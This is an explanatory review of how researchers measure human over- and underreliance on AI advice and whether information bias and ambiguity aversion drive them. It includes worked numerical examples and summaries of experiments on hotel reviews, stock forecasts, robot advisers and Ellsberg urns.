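# How cognitive biases cause over- and underreliance on AI advice, and how remedies should vary with the user and the task

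## What counts as relying too much or too little on AI advice?

Doctors, loan officers, investors and chatbot users now take advice from artificial intelligence (AI) systems but make the final decision themselves. For example, a system suggests a diagnosis or flags a hotel review as fake, and a person accepts, rejects or adjusts the suggestion. Relying on AI advice means acting on it. Because people and AI systems both make mistakes, people can rely on the advice too much or too little. Overreliance is following wrong advice when one's own judgement was right, or delegating a decision to the system when one should not. Underreliance is rejecting right advice when one's own judgement was wrong. Appropriate reliance is following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

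Concern about the two errors predates today's AI. In 1997 the automation researchers Parasuraman and Riley described the "misuse" and "disuse" of machines, and psychologists have long studied how people use advice from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) lists automation bias (deferring too readily to a machine) among the usual explanations for overreliance, and algorithm aversion (ignoring or avoiding a machine even when it is accurate) among those for underreliance. It is an open question whether two more general biases, information bias and ambiguity aversion, also contribute. Researchers need to define what counts as an error before they can attribute it to any of these biases.

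### Answer, advice, revision

In the standard experiment, which comes from research on human advice, a person answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ran it with an AI advisor and 200 online participants. Each participant judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, and could change each judgement after seeing the AI's. Each correct decision earned 12 cents. The first answer is important because it records what the person would have done alone.

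On a question with two options, a first answer that differs from the advice means that exactly one of them is right. The person then stays or switches, which gives four outcomes:

| First answer | AI advice | What the person does | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Stays | Correct reliance on oneself |
| Right | Wrong | Switches | Incorrect reliance on the AI (overreliance) |
| Wrong | Right | Switches | Correct reliance on the AI |
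| Wrong | Right | Stays | Incorrect reliance on oneself (underreliance) |

Schemmer and colleagues measure these with two rates: how often people adopt correct advice after a wrong first answer, and how often they reject wrong advice after a right one. A perfect user would score 100% on both. Participants who saw only the AI's verdict scored about 30% on the first and 72% on the second, so they rejected most of the AI's useful corrections and accepted more than a quarter of its harmful ones. When the system highlighted the words behind its verdict, the first rate rose to 39%, while the second, at 69%, did not change significantly.

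This count excludes cases where the person's first answer and the advice agree. If someone first answers "fake", the AI says "fake" and their final answer is "fake", they may have relied on the AI or on their own reading, and researchers cannot tell which from the data. Not all researchers exclude such cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used an older definition, under which anyone who ends up wrong after wrong advice has overrelied, even if they gave the same wrong answer before seeing the advice. Another ten used the four outcomes above. Overreliance rates from two articles may therefore be based on different events.

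The four outcomes also don't cover every case when there are more than two options, because a person and an AI can then disagree and both be wrong. This was possible in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, where von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to classify fictitious patients as having a cold, influenza or dengue fever.

This design differs from many real decisions, which include no independent first answer, as Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*. People who have just committed themselves to an answer may also cling to it, so some of the underreliance in these experiments could come from the procedure. Even so, 20 of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis used this design, because researchers can't observe the four outcomes without a first answer.

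### Moving part of the way

When the answer is a number, people often move some distance towards the advice without adopting it. Weight of advice is the share of the distance from the first estimate to the advice that a person moves when revising:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a user guesses that a town has 40,000 inhabitants, the AI estimates 60,000, and the user settles on 45,000. The user has moved 5,000 of the 20,000 between the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.25. The weight is 0 if the user ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it outright. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) used this formula to compare responses to AI and human advice. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimated a closely related weight in a forecasting experiment, where participants gave a company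 AI's recommendation a fitted weight of 0.65 in their final forecasts (95% confidence interval 0.42 to 0.79).

Whether a weight of 0.25 or 0.65 is too much or too little depends on how accurate the AI is relative to the user. If their errors are independent and neither tends to guess high or low, the most accurate way to combine their estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. When the AI's typical error is half the user's, its estimate should get a weight of 0.8, so a user who gives it 0.25 is underrelying. When the AI's typical error is twice the user's, the right weight is 0.2, and 0.25 is slightly too much.

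### Trust and reliance

Reliance is a behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude, roughly the expectation that an advisor will help one reach one's goals in a situation where one could get hurt. Schemmer and colleagues illustrate the difference with a bank client, who may distrust the advisor but still conclude that following the advice is the best option available, or may trust the advisor in general but turn down one particular recommendation. Schoeffer and colleagues call trust neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, since time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do.

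In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their willingness to rely on an AI system correlated moderately (0.425) with how often they followed its recommendations, accounting for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. A trust questionnaire is therefore a poor substitute for observing what people do with advice, and it cannot show whether they followed the right pieces of advice.

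### Why an error is not yet a bias

The four outcomes depend on what turned out to be true, which the person could not know when deciding. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that researchers should compare a decision with the best response to the information the person had. Someone who reads a forecast of probable rain and takes an umbrella has decided well, even if the day stays dry. Researchers can call a decision biased only if that information, including the rule for scoring answers, would have let a perfectly rational reader work out the best response. Of 39 studies of AI-assisted decisions that claimed to find biased behaviour, only 10 gave participants enough information to meet this standard in at least one condition.

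In the hotel-review experiment, the AI was 86% accurate on reviews in general, but the researchers picked 16 reviews on which it was right exactly half the time, and they gave participants no figures on its performance. A participant who knew the 86% figure and reasonably followed every verdict would have scored 8 out of 16, and all 8 errors would have counted as "overreliance". The rates of 30% and 72% are therefore sound as counts of errors but weak evidence of irrationality.

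Even a fully informed user has to accept some errors. Schemmer and colleagues note that if an AI's mistakes follow no pattern a person could detect, the best policy is to always follow the AI if it is more accurate than the person and never follow it if it is less accurate.

### A worked example

Take 100 questions with two options each, on which an AI is right 80 times, independently of the user. One user would get 70 right alone. The user and the AI are then both right on 56 questions (70% of 80) and both wrong on 6. They disagree on the other 38, where the AI is right 24 times and the user 14 times. If the user adopts the AI's answer in a share *p* of disagreements, with no sense of which ones, the expected score is

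56 + 24*p* + 14(1 − *p*) = 70 + 10*p*.

A second user would get 90 right alone. Here both are right on 72 questions and both wrong on 2, and in the 26 disagreements the AI is right 8 times and the user 18 times. The score is

72 + 8*p* + 18(1 − *p*) = 90 − 10*p*.

| | Underreliance errors | Overreliance errors | Both wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **User right on 70** | | | | |
| Never adopts the AI's answer (*p* = 0) | 24 | 0 | 6 | 70 |
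| Adopts it half the time (*p* = 0.5) | 12 | 7 | 6 | 75 |
| Always adopts it (*p* = 1) | 0 | 14 | 6 | 80 |
| Tells good advice from bad perfectly | 0 | 0 | 6 | 94 |
| **User right on 90** | | | | |
| Never adopts the AI's answer (*p* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 2 | 90 |
| Adopts it half the time (*p* = 0.5) | 4 | 9 | 2 | 85 |
| Always adopts it (*p* = 1) | 0 | 18 | 2 | 80 |
| Tells good advice from bad perfectly | 0 | 0 | 2 | 98 |

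Suppose something makes both users follow the AI in all disagreements instead of half. The first user makes 12 fewer underreliance errors and 7 more overreliance errors, a gain of 5 points. The second makes 4 fewer and 9 more, a loss of 5. Both users replace underreliance errors with overreliance errors, and whether this helps depends on whether the user or the AI is more accurate. If the first user cannot tell good advice from bad, the best policy is to follow the AI in every disagreement, which still produces 14 overreliance errors even if the user has no bias.

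For a user who adopts advice indiscriminately, the slope is the AI's accuracy minus the user's, whether or not their mistakes are independent. Overlap between their mistakes does change the ceiling. If the AI failed only on questions that the first user also got wrong, even perfect discrimination would yield 80 rather than 94.

### Separating how much from which

A low score can thus come from taking the AI's side too often or too rarely, or from taking it on the wrong questions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, give a way to measure the two separately. Their reliance level is the probability that a person ends up with the AI's answer, given that the person's own answer was different. This is the *p* of the example. They then compare the person's actual score with three others:

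- The baseline is the score from always following the more accurate of the two sources, 80 for the first user.
- The benchmark is the score of an ideal chooser who sees the question, the person's first answer and the advice, and picks the source more likely to be right each time.
- The constrained benchmark is the score of the same ideal chooser when forced to side with the AI exactly as often as the person did.

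The reliance loss is the gap between the benchmark and the constrained benchmark, and it comes from accepting the AI's answer too often or too rarely overall. The discrimination loss is the gap between the constrained benchmark and the actual score, and it comes from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the gap between the baseline and the benchmark to express them as shares of what combining person and AI could add.

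For example, the first user scores 75 at *p* = 0.5. If the questions always contain enough clues to show who is right, the benchmark is 94. An ideal chooser limited to siding with the AI on 19 of the 38 disagreements would choose 19 of the 24 where it is right, and score 89. So the user's shortfall consists of 5 points of reliance loss and 14 of discrimination loss. If the questions contain no clues, the benchmark falls to 80. The constrained chooser can do no better than pick at random and scores 75, so the whole shortfall of 5 points is reliance loss. The user's answers are the same in both cases, but the diagnosis and the sensible remedy differ. An experimenter who does not know what participants could have worked out cannot tell which case applies.

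This distinction changed the interpretation of a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Explanations of the AI's answers did not improve performance, and the experimenters suspected that the explanations had made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that people sided with the AI more often than the ideal chooser would, but that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. Their main estimate of the benchmark is generous because it assumes the ideal chooser knew the observed data in advance, but they report that a more cautious estimate supports the same conclusions. The framework covers only choices between two answers, so it does not extend to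 numerical estimates, where people can settle on a value in between.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, because their effect on following the AI did not differ detectably between trials where it was right and trials where it was wrong.

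*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets, with over 41,000 decisions on matters such as skin cancer, fake videos and news headlines. The AI was right 77% of the time, and people's first answers differed from it in about a third of cases. In these disagreements, people adopted the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore showed a limited ability to tell correct advice from wrong advice, and they leaned heavily towards their own answers.

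Two of the datasets resemble the two users above. In one, people judged hotel reviews with 51% accuracy, compared with the AI's 87%, and simply taking more advice would have helped them. In the other, people classified book reviews with 88% accuracy, compared with the AI's 84%. Their overall readiness to accept advice was already close to neutral, but they lacked the ability to spot the AI's mistakes.

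### Conversations are harder to score

All of these measures need the user's first answer, a distinct piece of advice and a correct solution. A conversation with a language-model chatbot may lack all three. Ibrahim and colleagues describe users who refine their questions over many turns while the system's framing gradually affects their thinking, so no single moment separates the user's own view from the advice. A reply can also be partly right, and it is unclear whether a user who accepts its argument but rejects its recommendation has relied on it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) points out that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer to score against.

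Ibrahim and colleagues suggest other evidence, such as how much of the system's text remains in the user's final draft, whether users check its sources, and whether they reach their goals, measured days or weeks later if necessary. For open-ended tasks, they propose defining overreliance as relying on the system and not achieving the desired outcome. This definition makes it possible to score reliance without an answer key, but it also counts a well-founded decision to rely on advice as overreliance if the outcome is bad.

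## Does wanting more information make people lean on AI advice too much?

Information bias is the tendency to seek or pay for information that could not change one's decision. People with this bias may ask an AI for advice they do not need. Asking does not by itself make their decisions worse, and they overrely on the advice only if they then give it too much weight. Experiments show fairly clearly that people want useless information. There is less evidence that wanting it leads them to overuse it, and hardly any of that evidence involves AI.

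### A test that cannot change the treatment

The idea comes from research on medical reasoning. In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) gave people problems about fictitious diseases. In one, a patient has an 80% chance of having "globoma". If she doesn't have it, she has either "popitis" or "flapemia". Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. The doctor can order an "ET scan", which is always positive for popitis and always negative for flapemia. For globoma, it is equally likely to be positive or negative. Participants had to decide whether the doctor should order the scan.

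Many subjects said yes, even if the scan was costly. To see why this is a mistake, imagine 100 such patients, with the 20 who don't have globoma split evenly between the other two diseases. Of the 80 with globoma, 40 test positive and 40 negative. The 10 with popitis all test positive and the 10 with flapemia all test negative. So 50 patients test positive and 50 test negative, and 40 in each group have globoma. Whatever the result, the chance of globoma is still 80% and the doctor should treat for it.

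Each scan result rules out one of the rarer diseases, which may be why the scan seems worth having. But the doctor has to choose a treatment, and the best one is the same whatever the result.

### What a piece of advice is worth

The value of information is how much better a decision is expected to be with the information than without it. To calculate it, one finds the best choice after each possible message, averages the expected results, weighted by how likely each message is, and subtracts the expected result of the best choice without a message. If the best choice is the same whatever the message, the value is zero. The value is never negative for someone who uses free information correctly, since they can ignore it.

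Suppose a question has two options, A and B, and an AI answers 75% of such questions correctly, whichever option is right. A user is 90% sure of A, and is right 90% of the time when this sure. The AI says B. Either A is correct and the AI is wrong, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225, or B is correct and the AI is right, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The chance that A is correct is therefore

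0.225 / (0.225 + 0.075) = 0.75.

The user should now be less sure of A but still choose it. The user would also choose A if the AI agreed, so the advice has no value for this decision. If the user follows the AI anyway, their accuracy falls from 90% to the AI's 75%.

A second user is only 60% sure of A. When the AI says B, the two probabilities are 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.30, so B is now twice as likely as A and the user should switch.

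| | User 90% sure of A | User 60% sure of A |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A after the AI says A | 96% | 82% |
| Chance of A after the AI says B | 75% | 33% |
| Accuracy without advice | 90% | 60% |
| Accuracy if always following the AI | 75% | 75% |
| Value of the advice | 0 | 15 points |

More generally, if the user's best guess has probability *p* of being right and the AI has accuracy *q*, following the advice raises the user's chance of being right by *q* − *p* when *q* is greater than *p*. Otherwise the advice is worth nothing. If a correct answer pays $10, the second user should pay up to $1.50 for the advice and the first should pay nothing.

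The first user has to make two mistakes to end up at 75%. Asking for the advice is information bias, and following it is overreliance. A user who asks but sticks with A has wasted some time or money but is still right 90% of the time. The calculation covers only the decision at hand, so asking may not be a waste if the user wants to find out how good the AI is before relying on it for harder questions.

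### From seeking information to using it

The most direct evidence that the first mistake leads to the second comes from research that did not involve AI. In *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, Bastardi and Shafir (1998) gave Princeton and Stanford students hypothetical decisions in two versions. In the mortgage problem, students played a loan officer whose applicant had a good job and a solid credit history but had failed to pay a charge-card debt. One group learned that the debt was $5,000, and 71% of them rejected the application. Another group learned that the debt was either $5,000 or $25,000 and that they could find out which the next day.

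Most people would reject the applicant even with the smaller debt, so most had no need to wait. Yet 75% of the second group waited. They then learned that the debt was $5,000, which gave them the same facts as the first group, but most of them approved the loan. Two other problems, about registering for a course with a less popular professor and admitting a student with a B average, produced smaller shifts:

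| Problem | Chose to wait | Decision compared | Knew from the start | Could wait to find out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Course | 56% | Declined the course | 18% | 29% |
| College admission | 74% | Accepted the applicant | 57% | 46% |
| Mortgage | 75% | Approved the loan | 29% | 56% |

The last column includes everyone who had the option to wait, whether or not they took it. Those who waited were probably less decided to begin with, so comparing only them with the first group would exaggerate the effect.

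Bastardi and Shafir suggest that people who have waited for a fact infer that it must matter, since otherwise they would not have waited. They also suggest that people compare the news with what it might have been. This comparison alone could explain much of the mortgage result, because only the group that could wait had read about a possible $25,000 debt, which makes $5,000 look small. The same problem affects the admissions result, because only one group had read about a possible A average. In the course problem, however, both groups knew about the excellent professor they might have had, and the share who declined still rose by 11 percentage points.

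If the same thing happens with AI advice, a user who was ready to choose A might consult the system "just to be sure" and then feel that its answer should count because they asked for it. Information bias would then lead to overreliance. But the effect may not carry over, because an adviser's opinion is different from a fact about a debt, and people might behave differently when the stakes are real. Waiting for more information can also cause underreliance, by delaying the acceptance of good advice.

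People who want an AI's advice do not always act on it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports an experiment with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to keep and how much to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT, some with another person and some with no one. Participants preferred the AI's advice to a person's, but neither kind changed how much they gave. How much to give is partly a question of values, and people may be harder to persuade about values than about facts.

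### What people pay for an algorithm's forecasts

In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured how much people would pay for advice and how far they followed it. In their first experiment, 311 students at the University of Osaka looked at charts showing a year of prices for unnamed American stocks and forecast each price 30 days later. Each forecast earned 20 points, minus one for each percentage point of error. After ten charts, the students went through the same charts again with a chance to buy advice. One group could buy the forecasts of a machine-learning algorithm, another the average forecasts of 198 professional analysts, and a third the average forecasts of 233 other students. The students didn't know how accurate the forecasts were.

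Before the second pass, each student stated their willingness to pay, which is the most they would pay for a forecast, from 0 to 10 points. For each chart, a computer then drew a random price. If the price was no higher than the student's maximum, the student received the forecast and paid that price. Otherwise, the student got no forecast and paid nothing. This procedure, called the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism, rewards honesty because the stated maximum determines whether students buy but not what they pay. A student who understates it may miss a forecast worth buying, and one who overstates it may have to pay more than the forecast is worth to them.

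| | Algorithm | Analysts | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average willingness to pay | 4.97 | 4.21 | 3.02 |
| Average weight of advice | about 0.8 | about 0.8 | 0.57 |
| Change in forecast score with advice | +0.07 | +0.94 | +1.21 |
| Change in earnings after paying for advice | −3.08 | −2.17 | −1.43 |
| Highest maximum that would have avoided a loss | 0 | 1.94 | 1.11 |

Hanaki and colleagues had predicted that students would offer the most for the analysts' forecasts, but students offered at least as much for the algorithm's, although the difference was only marginally significant (p = 0.095). The algorithm's forecasts were the least accurate of the three. Judging from the figures, buyers paid about 3.1 points for each algorithm forecast and gained 0.07 points in accuracy. The same group's scores rose by 0.5 points on charts where they received no forecast, apparently just because they had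 a second try.

A weight of 0.8 is high for advice of this quality. If the student's and the algorithm's errors are independent, that weight is right only when the algorithm's typical error is half the student's. But much of the error in a stock forecast comes from price movements that neither could foresee, so relying heavily on the algorithm probably made the forecasts only slightly less accurate, and the students' main loss was the money they paid for the advice.

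In this experiment, students who offered more for the forecasts did not give them more weight, whichever forecasts they could buy. They should have if wanting information made people lean on it. The measure of weight excludes the roughly 10% of cases in which students moved away from the advice or went beyond it.

### Why feedback did not stop the overpayment

The students saw their results after the first set of charts but continued to overpay in the second. Perhaps they had too little feedback to learn from. Those who offered little saw few forecasts, so they had less chance to find out how good the advice was.

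Hanaki and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment in February 2026 with 201 participants and 20 rounds, each with its own chart. In every round, participants stated how much they would pay for the advice. Afterwards, they saw the true price, the error in the advice, what they would have earned by following it completely, and how their earnings had changed after paying for it. They saw this feedback even if they had not bought the advice. They also earned their spending points through a dull task with on-screen sliders, since people may spend money more freely when an experimenter has given it to them.

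Opening offers were lower than in the first experiment, averaging 3.03 points for the algorithm and 3.75 for the analysts among participants who read the same descriptions of the advisers. Hanaki and colleagues suggest that participants in the first experiment had offered more partly to satisfy their curiosity, which mattered less in the second because everyone got to see the advice afterwards. But the second experiment also changed the source of the money and the timing of the offers, so the size of this effect is unclear. Detailed descriptions of the advisers did not significantly change the offers.

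Participants still lost money on both kinds of advice, and lost more on the algorithm's. Three things help to explain why:

- They responded to the wrong result. When the algorithm's forecasts had improved their accuracy in earlier rounds, they offered more for the next one. Changes in their earnings after paying for advice did not have this effect. Someone who notices a gain of one point but overlooks a cost of three will keep buying.
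- They got better at the task. Their unaided forecasts improved by about two points between the first ten rounds and the last ten, so there was less left for advice to add. By the second half, the algorithm's forecasts no longer improved their scores by a statistically detectable amount.
- Their offers fell too slowly to keep up, by only about 0.04 points a round for the algorithm and 0.03 for the analysts.

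Participants in this experiment gave the algorithm's forecasts a weight of about 0.6, compared with 0.71 to 0.77 for the analysts'. This time, those who offered more for the algorithm's forecasts gave them more weight, about 0.03 to 0.06 for each extra point offered, but there was no such pattern for the analysts' forecasts. Offering more may not have caused people to rely more on the algorithm, because anyone who expects a forecast to be accurate has a reason both to offer more for it and to give it more weight.

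Neither experiment tested information bias in the strict sense, which means paying for information that could make no difference to a decision. The students paid more for a forecast than it was worth, but it could have changed their decisions, since a forecast can nearly always shift a numerical estimate a little.

### Paying too much and too little

An experiment in Toulouse came closer to the strict definition, because the researchers could calculate when advice was worth nothing. Bregolin, Hopfensitz and Panova (2026), in *Using Advice Without Considering Its Quality*, asked 307 people to guess the colour of a ball drawn from a jar of ten. Depending on the group, six or seven of the balls were green and the rest were blue. The advisers were pictures of robots on a screen, controlled by a simple program rather than an AI system or a person. Each robot was equally likely to be "perfect"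 (always right) or "defective" (right half the time). A robot of unknown quality was therefore right 75% of the time, like the AI in the example above.

Each round had two guesses, and the robot's advice was free for the first. For the second, which involved a new ball but the same robot, participants could buy advice for 5 points, in rounds where a correct guess earned 500. They did not yet know whether the first advice had been right, but its colour was a clue to the robot's quality. Most of the balls are green, so a perfect robot says "green" more often than a defective one. A robot that said "blue" is therefore more likely to be defective.

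With seven green balls, a robot that has said "blue" has a 37.5% chance of being perfect, so its next piece of advice has a 68.75% chance of being right. Guessing green without any advice is right 70% of the time, so the advice is worth nothing. In the other three cases it is worth far more than its price:

| Green balls | Robot's first advice | Chance that its next advice is right | Value of that advice in points |
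|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Green | 77% | 86 |
| 6 | Blue | 72% | 61 |
| 7 | Green | 79% | 46 |
| 7 | Blue | 69% | 0 |

Participants with one robot should always have bought advice when there were six green balls. With seven, they should have bought it only if the robot's first advice was "green". In the main groups, they bought it 55% of the time with six green balls and 49% with seven, and the colour of the first advice made no significant difference. They often paid for worthless advice, but they also passed up advice worth more than ten times its price. A general desire for information would explain only the first error.

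Buyers mostly followed the advice, and did so just as often after a robot had said "blue" as after it had said "green". So some participants made both mistakes that the user who was 90% sure of A would have to make. The mistakes did little harm here, because someone who always followed the worthless advice would be right 68.75% of the time instead of 70%, and would pay 1% of the prize for the advice.

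Many participants seem to have decided by habit. In the version of the task with one robot, about 28% to 35% either bought advice in every round or never bought it. Others tended to repeat their previous choice if their last guess had been right, even though each round had a new robot. In the version with two robots, the most common reason people gave for buying advice from both was that they liked to gather all the relevant information. Curiosity and wanting to feel more confident were also common reasons. These reasons fit information bias, but participants chose them from a list in a survey after the task.

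### Do people simply overestimate the advice?

A simpler explanation for overpaying is that people think the advice is better than it is. If the user who was 90% sure of A believed that the AI was right 95% of the time, its advice would seem to raise their accuracy by 5 percentage points, and switching to B when the AI recommended it would make sense. The user would ask for the advice and follow it, as in information bias, but the mistake would be overestimating the AI's accuracy.

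A price alone cannot distinguish these explanations. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) uses the same pricing mechanism to sell people the chance to use an AI tool on a task that pays $0.50 if they succeed. It treats their bids as a sign of how likely they think they are to succeed. But a user who bids $0.25 may expect to succeed at least half the time, or may want to see what the tool produces.

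The stock-forecasting results give the simpler explanation some support. In the second experiment, participants offered less for advice when they were more confident in their own forecast or expected it to be more accurate than the advice. The size of the offers also implies that participants expected the advice to help a lot. Participants who could buy the algorithm's advice lost about 7.3 of the 20 available points per chart on their unaided forecasts in the first ten rounds. Both experiments used the same charts, so the algorithm's forecast would have had to remove about two thirds of an error of that size to be worth the 4.97 points that students offered in the first experiment. Some students may well have believed it would. Repeated feedback should have corrected that belief, but a few lucky or unlucky forecasts can hide an adviser's true quality for a long time.

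The Toulouse results are harder to interpret. Bregolin and colleagues told participants how the robots worked, but only 21% to 36% of each group could work out that a robot was right 75% of the time. Some of the others may have bought advice because they overestimated its accuracy. But participants who rated their robot as more likely to be perfect were no more likely to buy its advice, which is hard to explain if their purchases depended on how accurate they thought it was.

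*Paying for confidence* (Eliaz and Schotter, 2010) provides the clearest evidence that people will pay for useless information even when they know exactly what it can tell them. A $20 prize was in box A or box B. The chance that it was in A was either 100% or 60%, and participants could pay $0.50 to learn which chance applied. Box A was the better choice in both cases, so knowing this could not help them win, yet 18 of 23 participants paid. In another group, participants first had to say which box they would choose in each case, and 11 of 21 still paid. When a third group got the same offer after choosing a box, only 1 of 21 paid.

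If curiosity alone had motivated people, the third group would have paid too. Eliaz and Schotter conclude that people want to feel confident at the moment they decide. The groups were small, but the result cannot be explained by participants overestimating the information's accuracy, because the researchers had told them all the probabilities.

Information bias is real, and overestimating an adviser is not the only reason people buy advice they don't need. But participants in this experiment paid $0.50 for reassurance about a choice that was right whatever they learned, so wanting the information gave them no reason to choose the wrong box. An AI that recommends B to someone who should choose A can do more harm. Where people have overpaid for an algorithm's advice and also relied on it heavily, a mistaken belief in its accuracy could explain both, and anchoring or automation bias could also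 contribute. To show that information bias adds to overreliance on AI, researchers would need to show that people who know how accurate the system is, and who ask for advice that should not change their minds, follow that advice more often than people who receive it without asking.

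## Does uncertainty about an AI's accuracy make people reject its advice?

Information bias is the tendency to seek information even when it cannot change a decision. According to *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018), Colin Camerer and Martin Weber argued that a dislike of missing information can explain this bias. People can also respond to missing information by avoiding the option it concerns. Ambiguity is uncertainty with unknown probabilities, and ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown odds, even when the unknown odds are as good on average.

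Users rarely know how accurate an AI is on the kind of question they are asking, so ambiguity aversion could lead them to reject good advice. The few experiments that have measured both attitudes to ambiguity and responses to a machine give this idea little support so far. A more direct test is under way.

### Two urns

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2024), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, used a version with two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn holds 49 white and 51 red balls. The unknown urn holds only green and yellow balls, in proportions the participant doesn't know. The participant bets on white, green or yellow, the experimenter draws one ball from each urn, and the participant wins if the chosen colour comes up. Of 58 people who got no further explanation, 45% bet on white, 41% on green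 and 14% on yellow.

No single set of probabilities can justify the bet on white. Someone who thinks white is the best bet must think that green and yellow each have at most a 49% chance of coming up. But every ball in the unknown urn is green or yellow, so the two chances must add up to 100%. If green's chance is at most 49%, yellow's is at least 51%, which makes yellow a better bet than white.

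The bet on white therefore conflicts with subjective expected utility, the standard theory of rational choice. Under that theory, people assign a probability to everything that might happen and choose the option with the best expected result.

### From urns to AI advice

Economists have since built models that allow the bet on white. One is the alpha-maxmin rule, under which a person looks at the worst and the best case for each option and gives each a fixed weight:

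value = α × worst case + (1 − α) × best case

The number α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher α means more pessimism. *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox* (Jabarian and Lazarus, 2022) credits the rule to Ghirardato and colleagues (2004). In an earlier model by Gilboa and Schmeidler, only the worst case counts (α = 1).

The worst case for a bet on green is an urn with no green balls, and the best case is an urn full of them, so the bet is worth 1 − α. A bet on yellow is worth the same. Anyone with an α above 0.51 values both bets at less than 49% and bets on white. No single set of probabilities fits this choice, because the person imagines an urn full of yellow balls when considering green and an urn full of green balls when considering yellow.

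Now suppose a developer tells users that an AI is right in 65 to 95 of 100 cases and has no more precise figure. Under the rule, a user treats the AI as if its accuracy were

0.65α + 0.95(1 − α) = 0.95 − 0.30α.

Take a user who knows that they are right 75% of the time alone, and who must choose between their own answer and the AI's:

| α | Accuracy the user acts on | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | Follows the AI |
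| 0.5 | 80% | Follows the AI |
| 0.67 | 75% | Indifferent |
| 0.8 | 71% | Keeps own answer |
| 1 | 65% | Keeps own answer |

The user with an α of 0.8 rejects the advice, although the midpoint of the range, 80%, is better than their own 75%. If the AI's true accuracy is 80% and its mistakes are independent of the user's, the two disagree on 35 of 100 two-option questions. The AI is right on 20 of these and the user on 15. By always keeping their own answer, the user makes 20 underreliance errors and avoids 15 overreliance errors, so they score 5 points lower than if they had always followed the AI. They would lose 20 points if the AI's true accuracy were 95%, but gain 10 if it were 65%.

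The width of the range matters as much as the user's pessimism. If the developer narrowed the range to 75 to 85 cases, the same user would treat the AI as 77% accurate and follow it, even though the midpoint would still be 80.

A refusal alone does not prove ambiguity aversion, because a user who believed that the AI was right 71% of the time would refuse too. Ellsberg's example reveals ambiguity aversion because people can bet on either colour, and researchers could do something similar with an AI by also offering bets that it is wrong. A user who believes it is right 71% of the time should treat such a bet as having a 29% chance of winning. The ambiguity-averse user puts the chance that the AI is wrong anywhere from 5% to 35% and, with an α of 0.8, treats the bet as having only an 11% chance of winning. This user's values for the two bets, 71% and 11%, add up to 82%, and the 18-point shortfall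 from 100% is the sign of ambiguity aversion.

All this assumes that users know their own accuracy, which few do, and ambiguity about one's own judgement can change the result.

### A test under way

On 31 August 2026, Nguyen (2026), in *Ambiguous Reliability and the Weight of Advice*, registered a trial that uses the same range. It is due to end on 31 December 2026. The plan is for 300 people to estimate the calories in three photographed meals, see an AI's estimate of each and then revise their own. More accurate final estimates earn more. Before they start, participants read a page about the AI, which differs between three groups in one statement:

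- 50 participants read nothing about its accuracy.
- 125 read that it was accurate in 80 of 100 test cases.
- 125 read that test results had varied, with 65 to 95 accurate cases in every 100, and that the tests could not narrow this down.

An estimate counts as accurate if it is within 15% of the true value. All participants see the same AI estimates, so any difference between the groups' responses must come from the statement or from chance. The main outcome is the weight of advice, averaged over the three meals.

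Participants also choose between bets on two real urns, one of known and one of unknown composition, before they read about the AI. A few choices measure a person's attitude toward unknown odds imprecisely, so Nguyen measures it again at the end with different questions and uses both results to correct for the error.

Nguyen predicts that ambiguity-averse people will give the advice less weight when they see the range than when they see the single figure, and that people who like ambiguity will give it more. These effects could cancel out, so a comparison of group averages alone might show no difference even if the range affected individuals.

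The design also accounts for two other reasons why a range might make people reject the advice. They might infer that the AI is right less than 80% of the time, so Nguyen asks for their best guess of its accuracy and the lowest and highest figures they think possible. The range might also confuse them, so they rate how clear the statement was and how certain they feel. If the range works as intended, it will make them less certain without making the statement less clear.

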